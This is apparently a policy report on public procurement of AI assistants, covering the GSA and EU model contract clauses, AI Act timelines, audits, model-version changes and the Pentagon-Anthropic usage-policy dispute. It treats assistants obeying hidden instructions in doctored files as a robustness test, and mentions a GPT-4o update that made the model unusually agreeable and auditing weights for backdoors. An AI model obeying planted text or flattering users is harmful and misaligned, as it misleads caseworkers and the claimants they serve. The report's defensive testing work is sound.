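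Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter text will do much less harm, but warns that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Vendors cannot test for something that each official may define differently. The vague wording, combined with the power to suspend an LLM at any time, gives officials a way to punish a developer for answers they dislike. It could also cast doubt on legitimate safety tests, because a vendor that fails one may suspect a political motive.

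Tillipman also influenced how the clause protects government data. She had proposed asking whether information exists because the government used the AI, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single record does. GSA adopted a very similar definition of government data. For example, if officials at the benefits agency asked the assistant 400 questions about cutting heating payments, the vendor could infer an unannounced policy from its usage logs. The clause therefore treats those logs as sensitive.

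ACT (2026), a trade association that raised the concerns of small businesses, objected that the June draft did not require the government to disclose how it evaluated neutrality. It feared that companies could lose contracts arbitrarily and then have to pay decommissioning costs. The 25% cap limits those costs, but the risk of arbitrary decisions is hard to remove completely because M-25-22 advises agencies to keep their test data away from vendors. The benefits agency could still publish the rules of its neutrality test, as it does for hidden text. Except in an emergency, it could also show a vendor the answers that failed before suspending its product.

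## What the EU model clauses for AI require

European public buyers can attach the EU model contractual clauses for AI to their contracts, but they have no equivalent of GSA's mandatory clause. The model clauses are voluntary templates that take most of their duties from the AI Act. They would give the benefits agency strong rights to documents and audits, but the agency would have to decide how often the assistant may be wrong.

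### Who wrote the clauses and which version to use

The clauses began as standard terms that the City of Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithms. Jeroen Naves of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken adapted them to the draft AI Act in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Legal and financial experts from a network of European cities reviewed the text with a Commission department and a group of large public buyers, according to Living-in.EU's *AI Procurement Clauses*.

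A Commission-backed forum for officials shared a version of the model clauses in April 2023 (Living-in.EU) and published an updated one on 29 September 2023 (Public Buyers Community, *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*). Another update followed on 5 March 2025, after the EU adopted the AI Act. The main text is now the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which the Commission calls a working document and not its official position.

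The clauses are a schedule to a longer contract, and the buyer has to write the rest, including the terms on payment, acceptance and liability. The acceptance terms are important because the clauses define delivery as the moment when the supplier announces that the system meets all agreed conditions. The buyer should add that it owes nothing until the system has passed the buyer's own test.

The model clauses have a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for everything else. The AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits as high-risk. A listed system is exempt if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A bidder might claim this exemption for an assistant that summarises files, but the argument would be weak if the assistant also recommends approving or refusing benefits. A provider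 that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system, so the agency should ask for that document.

Albert Sanchez-Graells points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2023 light version had no default terms on quality management, corrective action or audit. According to Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*, the commentary published with the 2025 update advises buyers to include audit mechanisms and technical documentation even where a system poses no clear risk. An agency that is unsure which version to use would do better to start with the high-risk one and delete what it doesn't need, since an unnecessary clause is easier to notice than a missing one.

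### The high-risk version, clause by clause

| Subject (article) | What the supplier must do | What the buyer fills in or chooses | Proof the supplier owes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management (2) | Find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test before delivery | The system's intended purpose | A current record of risks, measures and tests |
| Data governance (3) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check it for bias | A list of data sets | An account of where the data came from and how the supplier prepared it |
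| Technical documentation (4) | Hand over the documentation and instructions for use | Language and copying rights | The documents, including signed test reports |
| Logs (5) | Make the system record events automatically | Whether to have real-time access | The logs it controls, at the end of the contract |
| Transparency (6) | Make the output clear enough to interpret and use properly | All specific measures | Guidance in the instructions for use |
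| Human oversight (7) | Let staff understand, override and stop the system | Any specific measures | An assessment of the oversight the system needs |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (8) | Reach an "appropriate level" of each | Accuracy levels and protective measures | Test results and a description of security measures |
| Quality management (10) | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents | Nothing | The latest procedures, on request |
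| Explanation of outputs (14, optional) | Help the buyer explain the system's role in a decision | Whether to include it, and how much | Technical information, possibly including source code |
| Data rights (15–17) | Use the buyer's data only for the contract, and destroy it on request | Exceptions for each data set | Evidence of destruction, if the buyer demands it |
| Audit (20) | Cooperate with an audit each year or after any substantial modification | Whether to use an independent auditor | Everything needed to show compliance, with access to staff and premises |

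The supplier must also assess whether it complies with the clauses before delivery (Article 11) and correct any breach immediately (Article 13). No outsider checks that assessment unless the agency uses its right to audit.

The testing duty is one of the stronger terms. The supplier must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, and must run tests in the agency's environment if the agency asks. But the supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2023 version required it to judge this "reasonably", a word the 2025 update dropped. The agency could restore that word, or make the decision jointly with the supplier.

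The clauses require much more documentation than vendors usually volunteer. The vendors in the FactSheet study often reported no results, whereas a supplier under these clauses must provide test logs, the metrics it used and every test report, dated and signed. It must also describe any pre-trained model it built on and the licence for that model. However, these documents are due only by delivery, after the agency has chosen the supplier. An agency that wants test reports to influence the award must also request them in the solicitation.

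The data clauses may not protect what caseworkers type and upload. They ban the supplier from using the agency's "Data Sets" for other purposes, but define these as data used in developing the system. A claimant's file that the assistant only summarises is arguably not development data, so the ban might not stop the supplier from using it to improve a different product. Data protection law restricts what the supplier may do with personal data, but queries can reveal an agency's plans without naming anyone. The agency should list uploads, queries and answers in Annex B, where it describes the data sets, and state that the same limits apply to them.

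The agency can keep the first paragraph of the clause on explanations and drop the rest. That paragraph only requires the supplier to help the agency give a claimant a meaningful explanation of the AI's role. The full clause also covers source code and training data, which the developer of a commercial model would almost certainly refuse to hand over.

The agency pays its auditor, and it also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for the supplier's audit costs unless the audit finds a breach. The supplier must fix any defects by a reasonable deadline, and the agency may publish the audit's conclusions.

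### What the AI Act requires of the agency itself

The clauses mostly restate the duties of a "provider", the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The Act calls the agency a "deployer" and gives it separate duties. The agency must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. It must also register its use of the system in an EU database and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

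The agency needs the supplier's help with several of these duties, but the template makes some of that help optional. For example, the supplier must help with the agency's fundamental rights assessment only if the contract includes optional Article 12. A claimant harmed by a decision based on the system's output can demand an explanation from the agency, but the supplier's duty to help the agency explain is also optional. The agency should treat both duties as mandatory.

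An agency can also become a provider by accident. If it buys a general office chatbot not sold for high-risk work and then tells caseworkers to use it to assess eligibility, the Act transfers the provider's duties to the agency. The agency would then have to produce the technical documentation and conformity assessment itself, despite knowing almost nothing about how the model was trained. A buyer that plans such a use should state it in the solicitation so that the bidder takes on those duties.

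### When the high-risk duties start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

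Systems already on the market have longer to comply. The Act applies to them only once their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The grace period depends on when the supplier first sold that type and model of system, and it also covers later copies if the design stays the same.

Suppose the agency signs a three-year contract in March 2027 for an assistant that goes into use that summer. Unless the assistant's design changes significantly after 2 December, the contract could end in March 2030 without the Act's high-risk duties ever applying to the assistant. Even an agency that buys in 2029 might be offered an older product still within the grace period. The contract may be an agency's only source of these rights until August 2030, so agencies have good reason to use the clauses now instead of waiting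 for the law.

The 2026 changes also let small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management requirement in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for the smallest firms. The model clauses predate this change and set out the full list of procedures for every vendor. A buyer that copies Article 10 of the clauses unchanged may therefore require more of a small vendor than the Act will.

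### Standards, and what a buyer can cite meanwhile

The Act describes its requirements in general terms and relies for technical detail on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

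The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards, including risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to finish them by April 2025. The deadline later moved to August 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's timeline.

To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC allowed them to skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exceptional measure. The two bodies deal with comments from the consultation in the next version, so they can publish a standard before answering known objections.

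The first standard written to support the Act was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Much of the rest is unfinished. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 35 documents from the AI committee in development and 18 published, some of which are background reports that set no requirements.

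An agency writing a solicitation now can cite EN 18286, or an equivalent, as evidence for the quality management clause. It should not treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as equivalent without further proof, because the European Commission says the ISO/IEC standard's goals and definitions don't match the Act's requirements. For accuracy and resistance to attack, the agency needs its own test and threshold. It could also require the supplier to follow any relevant harmonised standard that appears during the contract. If so, it should keep its own threshold as a minimum, because a supplier might otherwise argue that the new standard replaces the agency's test.

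### Whether the clauses are an empty shell

Sanchez-Graells, who studies procurement law, argues that the clauses impose no substantive requirements on how suppliers develop AI or how public bodies use it. He calls Article 8 "an empty shell" because it calls for appropriate accuracy and robustness but leaves the details to Annexes G and H, which the buyer has to complete. In his view, few buyers have the skill to write good annexes, and those that do hardly need the template. Most will cite a standard or accept what the vendor proposes, so companies and standards bodies will in effect write the rules.

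Annex G supports his criticism. Under the heading "Levels of accuracy", it contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. Annex H requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and mentions inputs designed to make a model fail, which would cover hidden text, but it includes no number or test.

Suppose the agency signs the contract without completing either annex, and the assistant then obeys hidden instructions in 14 of 200 doctored files. The agency says this is not an appropriate level of robustness. The supplier replies that no affordable product does better, and experts are left to argue the point. The contract documents would contain an accuracy figure, because the supplier must state one in the instructions for use, but the supplier would have chosen it. If Annex H had allowed at most two failures in 200, the 14 failures would clearly breach the contract.

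The criticism does not apply to the whole template. Even if every annex is blank, a supplier breaches the contract by withholding its test reports, keeping no logs or refusing an audit. Article 7 also requires a way to override the system and stop it safely, which an official can check quickly. The template's requirements are fairly strong for documents and access, but weak for measured performance and behaviour under attack.

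The clauses also rely less on standards than they did in 2023, when the logging clause required suppliers to follow recognised standards where available. The 2025 text mentions harmonised standards only under quality management. Buyers now have to answer the harder questions themselves or choose to leave them to standards bodies. Deferring to those bodies may not help much, because a standard written for every kind of high-risk AI is unlikely to specify how often an assistant may misread one country's benefit rules.

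Sanchez-Graells's doubts about how standards bodies work have some official support. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman called for more transparency in how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for leaving the blanks, because the same template has to serve a city buying a parking algorithm and a ministry buying facial recognition. A fixed accuracy level that suits one could be too strict or dangerously lax for the other. It could also breach the EU rule that requirements must be proportionate and linked to the contract. The Public Buyers Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses to pilot in procurements of AI* asks buyers to judge case by case whether each section is sufficient and proportionate, and to adapt it to the purchase.

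This argument justifies leaving the numbers open, but not omitting examples. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of well-developed options for each annex, which would preserve flexibility and support the buyers who most need help. The Commission could publish one completed set for benefits assistants and another for facial recognition, each with a test method and an explanation of how to choose the threshold. Sanchez-Graells also wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them. That would do more for agencies without experts, but it would need new legislation and could delay even harmless purchases.

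Until such a library exists, the agency can fill in the annexes with requirements it has already written for the solicitation:

| Annex | Possible wording for the benefits assistant |
| --- | --- |
| E, transparency | Every summary links each statement to the page of the file that supports it. |
| F, human oversight | A caseworker must open the claimant's file before the system accepts a decision. |
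| G, accuracy | The assistant gives the correct eligibility rule in at least 97% of 500 questions written by the agency. |
| H, robustness and security | The assistant obeys hidden text in at most two of 200 new doctored files, and cannot change payment records. |

It is hard to tell how often public bodies sign the clauses with a number in Annex G. The clauses exist in all EU languages, according to the Public Buyers Community's *Procurement of AI*, and Wall writes in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that they are fast becoming a reference for private companies' AI contracts too. Wall's claim is one lawyer's opinion, and neither translations nor a good reputation show that any public body has signed the clauses with that number filled in. Published contracts with completed annexes would be much better evidence.

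### General-purpose models behind a supplier's interface

The clauses seem to be written for a supplier that built the system or can at least inspect its internal workings. They have no terms for an integrator that sends each query to a general-purpose model on the model developer's servers, and several of the duties they impose fit that arrangement badly.

- **Training data.** The supplier must vouch for all the data used to develop the system, which would include the text that trained the underlying model. By default it must even hand over a copy on request. A supplier that cannot see this data will either exclude it in Annex B or sign a promise it cannot keep.
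- **Logs.** The supplier has to keep only the logs under its control. The model developer may hold the records that show what happened to a particular query.
- **Audit.** The agency may visit the supplier's premises and interview its staff, but the clauses contain no flow-down that would extend this right to the developer.
- **Updates.** The supplier owes a new conformity assessment when the supplier substantially modifies the system. If the developer replaces the model, the supplier can say that it modified nothing. The clauses also don't require advance notice of a replacement or let the agency stay on the old version.

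The AI Act fills part of this gap. It already requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 changes added fines for breaking this rule. But these duties apply between the developer and the supplier, and give the agency no rights of its own.

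The agency should therefore ask each bidder to show, before the award, its terms with the developer on version changes, log retention and adversarial testing. A bidder with only the developer's standard terms may have nothing to show. The agency could then require the bidder to run the model on servers the bidder controls, if the developer's licence allows it, or choose a developer that commits to keeping one version available throughout the contract.

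## Testing, audits and model changes after the award

Few developers will promise to keep one version of a model running for a whole contract. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a year old, and it did so on 30 November. An agency with a three-year contract should therefore expect at least one forced change of model, as well as smaller, unannounced changes.

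### Why the tested system may not be the one in use

A hosted assistant's answer to a caseworker's question depends on the model's weights, instructions, search tool, safety filters, settings and serving software. Companies can change any of these without renaming the product. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days, but researchers who had tested the model just before could not tell whether their results still held.

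Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) found in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a dated version name does not fully solve this problem. Over two months they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, four of them dated, and recorded the code OpenAI attached to each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Even the steadiest dated version returned 37 different codes, and its most common code appeared in less than a fifth of the answers. A new code may only mean different hardware, so the study does not show that any model became less safe. But a customer cannot use the name or the code to prove that today's system is the one it tested.

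An agency can monitor a hosted model for changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent short prompts every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months and compared the probabilities each model gave for the start of its reply. They found 37 likely changes. Monitoring one model this way would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but it works only where the host reveals those probabilities, and most hosts do not. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports lasting changes in eight of 53 hosted models within 23 days. In one case, the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

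These monitors detect that something changed, but not whether the assistant now follows hidden instructions more often, so the agency should run a proper retest whenever they detect a change. It should also retest whenever the assistant gains a new tool, even if the model stays the same. Once the vendor connects the assistant to email, a hidden instruction that could previously only distort a summary might make the assistant send a claimant's file to a stranger.

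### One replacement, from notice to decision

On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in its government cloud and automatically moved customers to GPT-4.1 where a matching service existed. Suppose the benefits agency's assistant ran on the old version. Microsoft's published rules would give roughly this timetable:

| Date | What Microsoft does | What the agency should do |
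| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 31 December | Offers GPT-4.1 for testing in its commercial cloud | Try invented files there, but no real claimants' records |
| By 30 January | Sends notice to the account holder, who may be the integrator | Get the notice from the integrator and book testers |
| Around 1 March | Offers GPT-4.1 in the government cloud | Test the complete assistant, with its filters and search tool |
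| Mid-March | Nothing further | Give the integrator the failures, then retest its repairs |
| 31 March | Retires the old version | Use the new version only if it has passed |

While both versions are running, the agency should test them on the same new doctored files. Suppose nine of the 200 files fool only one version, and eight of those nine fool the new one. If the versions were equally resistant, the new one would do this badly or worse in only about one in 50 such comparisons. The agency cannot make this comparison in April, because the old version will no longer be available. It should also run each file several times, because answers can vary between runs and the agency may not be able to control how much. On Anthropic's newer models, for example, customers can no longer adjust the setting that controls this variation.

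After the tests, the agency can accept the new version, accept it with limits or refuse it. If only the upload feature fails, caseworkers could keep using the assistant for questions about eligibility rules. If the agency refuses the new version entirely, it does not get the old model back, so it would need a second approved model or a way to work without the assistant. The GSA clause gives federal agencies a period to try a successor, but the agency still has to put its right to refuse and the fallback into the contract.

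The agency should also make sure that an untested model cannot go live by default. Microsoft does not automatically upgrade customers who reserve computing capacity, so if they do nothing, their service stops on the date their model is retired. An outage is inconvenient, but for a high-impact system it is safer than letting an untested model advise caseworkers.

The British government built GOV.UK Chat so that it can upgrade to new models, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). During two pilots, the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick the system. That result applies only to the models and filters in use at the time, so each upgrade needs a new test.

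### When a new requirement needs a new tender

A retest may show that the agency needs a requirement it did not think of before signing. Procurement law limits such additions because the winner could otherwise end up with a contract that nobody else could bid for. In *Pressetext* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice held that a substantial change to a public contract can amount to a new contract. Burness Paull's *Modifications To Contracts During Their Term (Regulation 72)* (2016) warns that such a contract may need a new procurement.

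Article 72 of the European Union's 2014 Directive turned this case law into rules. A change is substantial if it makes the contract materially different in character. It is also substantial if the new terms would have attracted other bidders or let a different bid win, if they shift the economic balance in the contractor's favour, or if they considerably extend the contract's scope. Replacing the contractor usually counts too. The European Commission's model AI clauses instead use "Substantial Modification" for an unplanned technical change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Those clauses define the purchased system to include new versions, so a new model can be a substantial modification under them without changing the contract.

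The Directive still allows several kinds of change without a new tender:

- **Planned changes.** The original documents can contain a "clear, precise and unequivocal" review clause that states what may change and when. There is no limit on value, but the change must not alter the contract's overall nature.
- **Small changes.** For services and supplies, the combined value must stay below both 10% of the original contract and the EU threshold for a full tender. On a €1.2 million contract the first limit is €120,000, so three additions of €35,000 would fit but a fourth would not.
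- **Necessary additions.** The buyer may add services that have become necessary if a different contractor could not provide them for economic or technical reasons and a switch would cause serious inconvenience or duplicate costs. Each addition may raise the price by up to 50% of the original value.
- **Unforeseeable events.** The same 50% limit applies if a diligent buyer could not have foreseen the need.

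The last exception will rarely help with hidden instructions, because researchers have described such attacks for years. A new kind of attack might qualify, but writing a review clause into the contract is much safer than arguing later about what a diligent buyer should have known.

The rules also limit how far an agency can relax a requirement. If the winner cannot meet the limit of two failures in 200 and the agency raises it to 20, a losing bidder could argue that it would have won under the looser limit. The rules apply even when the change settles a genuine dispute. In *Finn Frogne* (2016), the Danish authorities settled a dispute over a delayed emergency communications system by cutting the contract to a small part of its original size. The Court of Justice held that a material change of this kind needs a new tender unless the original documents provided for it.

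Britain's Procurement Act adds an exception for known risks. A buyer can name in its tender documents a risk that it cannot yet address in the contract, and may later modify the contract if the risk materialises and other conditions are met. An agency could, for example, name new forms of document attack.

In the United States, a contract change must stay within the scope of the original competition. Courts and the GAO ask whether the changed contract is essentially different from the original, and whether bidders could reasonably have expected the change. In *AT&T v. Wiltel* (1993), a federal appeals court let GSA add much faster data lines to a long telecommunications contract, partly because that contract already provided for service improvements. A solicitation that announces future model upgrades and new safety tests should similarly allow an agency to add them after the award.

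The government may have to pay for a change even when it is within the contract's scope. In many negotiated contracts, the contracting officer can order such a change, and the vendor can claim a fair price adjustment. The standard terms for commercial products instead require both sides to agree to any change in writing, so the vendor can ask for whatever price it wants or refuse.

| Change to the €1.2 million contract | EU position | US position | Who normally pays |
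| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retest with new files, as the contract requires | No change to the contract | No change to the contract | Vendor, within the agreed price |
| One more attack category under a review clause | Allowed | Within scope | Whoever the clause names |
| Unplanned red-team sessions for €30,000 | Allowed as a small change | Probably within scope | Agency |
| A move to dedicated servers for €400,000 | Needs one of the 50% exceptions | Depends on what bidders could expect | Agency |
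| A much looser failure limit | Probably needs a new tender | Open to protest if it changes what firms competed for | Agency should get a lower price if it is lawful |
| Letting the assistant decide claims | New tender | New competition | Agency |

Under the EU's *Termination of contracts* rule (Article 73), the buyer must be able to terminate the contract if a change should have led to a new tender.

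### What each level of access can check

A right to audit is of little use if the contract does not say what the auditor may see. Researchers usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they disagree on what "grey-box" means. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, instructions and tool records but not the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it for limited access to the internals, including the ability to train the model further. A contract should therefore list the records and tools the auditor will get, rather than rely on these labels.

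| Access | What an auditor can check | What may stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | Accuracy, and how often known attacks succeed | Rare failures, and why the system failed |
| Logs, instructions and tool records | Whether hidden text made the assistant open another file, and which version answered | Whether the underlying model has dangerous abilities |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples | What the model can do once someone trains away its refusals | How the developer built and tested it |
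| Weights and internal calculations | Signs of hidden behaviour that questions alone did not reveal | Whether the company follows its own safety rules |
| Development records | Where training data came from, what internal tests found, and whether the developer followed its release process | Events that nobody recorded, or records that the company withheld |

These kinds of access are not interchangeable. An auditor with the weights but no logs could not reconstruct what happened to one claimant's file. For this reason, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats access to code, documentation and internal test results as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

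The benefits agency can check most of what it cares about with access to outputs, logs and the exact version its caseworkers use. It would gain little from the weights, which few agencies have the staff to study. A defence ministry worried about a backdoor has a better reason to want the weights, since Charnock and colleagues note that tests of outputs alone have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

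Auditors also need enough time. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under Microsoft's March window, the benefits agency would have had 22 business days in the government cloud, enough time for one thorough evaluation but almost none for repairs.

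### Security, cost and secrecy

Vendors have reasonable objections to deep access. Auditors who can study the filters may learn how to defeat them, and token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving auditors temporary accounts, and letting them read the most sensitive documents only on site. Companies may lack the staff for this, but standard terms and a single contact person would reduce the work.

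More advanced methods could let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in public use. It would be unwise to make a 2026 contract depend on such a system.

Cost is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit of a leading developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take from a few weeks to a few months. It would rely heavily on what the company told the auditors and could miss deliberate concealment. A deeper audit, in which the auditors also confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, might cost $1 million or more. No agency should spend $600,000 on a basic audit for a contract worth $1.2 million.

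Agencies can share that cost. If ten of them split a $500,000 audit of the developer, each pays $50,000. The auditor could examine how the developer tests and releases its models, while each agency runs its own test of the finished assistant. This also helps keep the developer's records confidential, because only the auditor sees them and the agencies receive its conclusions. The agencies should choose the auditor themselves to avoid FedRAMP's problems with paid assessors.

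Auditors must also specify when the findings of a shared audit expire. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change, such as the model version or its safety settings. An audit of the developer's release process might stay useful for a year, whereas a test of the old GPT-4o version would provide no reliable evidence about GPT-4.1.

Brundage and colleagues would go further and make audits of whole companies part of public procurement, covering even models that a company uses only internally. Such audits would cover some of the largest risks, but the EU's subject-matter rule would probably bar them in a contract for a benefits assistant. They also recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. A buyer can apply the same principle if it states in the solicitation that a refusal counts as a failed test.

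### What government testers offer buyers

Government testing bodies could do much of this shared work. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, measures the capabilities and security of leading models. In March 2026 it agreed to help GSA evaluate AI on USAi, the government's shared AI platform. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two will produce guidelines for testing AI systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will also choose benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

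USAi is the clearest link between government testing and purchases. GSA says staff can use it to explore models before making procurement decisions. Bordoloi (2026) reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. But a model's results on USAi may not carry over to an integrator's finished product.

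Other federal programmes are further from everyday purchases:

- NIST launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models on data it does not release to developers, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, as Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, explains.
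- In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which spells the centre's name differently, says the benchmark should help agencies judge a model's risk.
- The National Security Agency has a key role in a voluntary model-testing programme, but its deputy director would not say which companies take part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A civilian buyer therefore cannot tell whether the model it wants has been through the programme.

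The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models under voluntary arrangements with developers. It also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which a British agency could use for its own hidden-text test. The institute does not certify products, and the Procurement Act does not require buyers to consult its findings.

Government test results therefore inform some purchases, but no general US or UK rule makes a pass from CAISI or the institute a condition of award. A universal pass mark would not suit every purchase, since testing a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry does little to show whether it can explain heating payments. But the testers could help ordinary buyers more by publishing which exact model versions they tested and sharing secret test sets for common risks such as hidden instructions.

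### Remedies when the agency depends on the vendor

Suppose a retest shows that the assistant now follows hidden instructions in 14 of 200 files, and the integrator does little about it. The agency's mildest remedy is to withhold part of the payment. The €1.2 million contract costs about €33,300 a month, so a 20% deduction is about €6,700 a month. If the repair would cost the integrator €100,000, it could accept the deduction for 14 months and still save money. If the deduction instead doubles each month until it reaches the full fee, the total withheld passes €100,000 in the fifth month. The agency should keep a record of how it estimated the harm, because some courts will not enforce deductions that look like punishment.

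A US agency can also send a cure notice, which tells the vendor what is wrong and sets a deadline for fixing it. Under the codified rules, an agency normally has to send one before it terminates a commercial contract for any failure other than late delivery. If the agency terminates for cause and a court later finds that the vendor was not at fault, the vendor is paid as though the agency had ended the contract for its own convenience. Dated test results and logs are therefore valuable even if the agency never goes to court.

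Damages are of limited help to an agency because standard US commercial terms generally exclude consequential damages for defects in products the government has accepted, unless the vendor gave an express warranty that says otherwise. The cost of finding and correcting hundreds of wrongly refused claims could well fall under that exclusion. The agency should test before acceptance and ask for a warranty that covers this cost. False test reports are a greater risk for the vendor. According to JD Supra, monitoring after the award could lead to action under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover up to three times its losses.

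EU buyers can also exclude a vendor from later tenders if serious or persistent failures under an earlier public contract led to early termination, damages or a similar sanction. This gives vendors a reason to avoid a formal finding of failure. An agency that settles quietly may get its own assistant repaired, but other agencies have a reason to want a formal finding because they may not learn about the failures otherwise.

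These remedies weaken once caseworkers depend on the assistant. The agency may have the right to suspend it the same day, but if 5,000 people then have to read every file in full, claimants could wait weeks for payments. The vendor knows this and can offer a slow repair or ask for more money. Officials may also be reluctant to run a test if acting on a bad result would be too disruptive.

The agency can keep some of its bargaining power by preparing to leave the supplier while the service is working well. M-25-22 recommends terms on knowledge transfer, moving data and models to another supplier, and clear pricing. It also tells agencies to ensure that the components needed to run and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary. The agency should own its test files and keep its own copies of the logs, since a new supplier will need both. It could also have caseworkers handle claims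 without the assistant for one day every three months. This would reduce output somewhat, but managers would learn how long they could suspend the assistant before payments ran late.

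## When the government demands fewer vendor restrictions

The benefits agency wants more safeguards than its vendors usually offer, but a government can also use its purchasing power to make a vendor remove limits that the vendor considers necessary for safety. The US Defense Department tried this in 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the dispute reached two federal courts.

### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" memo

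On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, sent senior officials an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). It gave them 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services. That language lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's usage policy forbids it.

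Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that this instruction can reasonably be read to cover technical guardrails as well as contract terms. On that reading, the department would avoid a model trained to refuse some lawful military requests.

The rest of the memo favours speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion". The EU's code of practice suggests 20 business days for a single thorough evaluation, which would take up nearly all of that time. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the areas where policies can block progress, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. He wrote that the "risks of not moving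 fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". However, the memo also requires systems to have replaceable components, which could help safety by making it easier to drop a model that fails a test.

### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

The Pentagon already had an agreement that conflicted with the memo, a two-year prototype deal with Anthropic. It was one of four "other transaction" agreements the Pentagon signed with AI companies in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good relationship before the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

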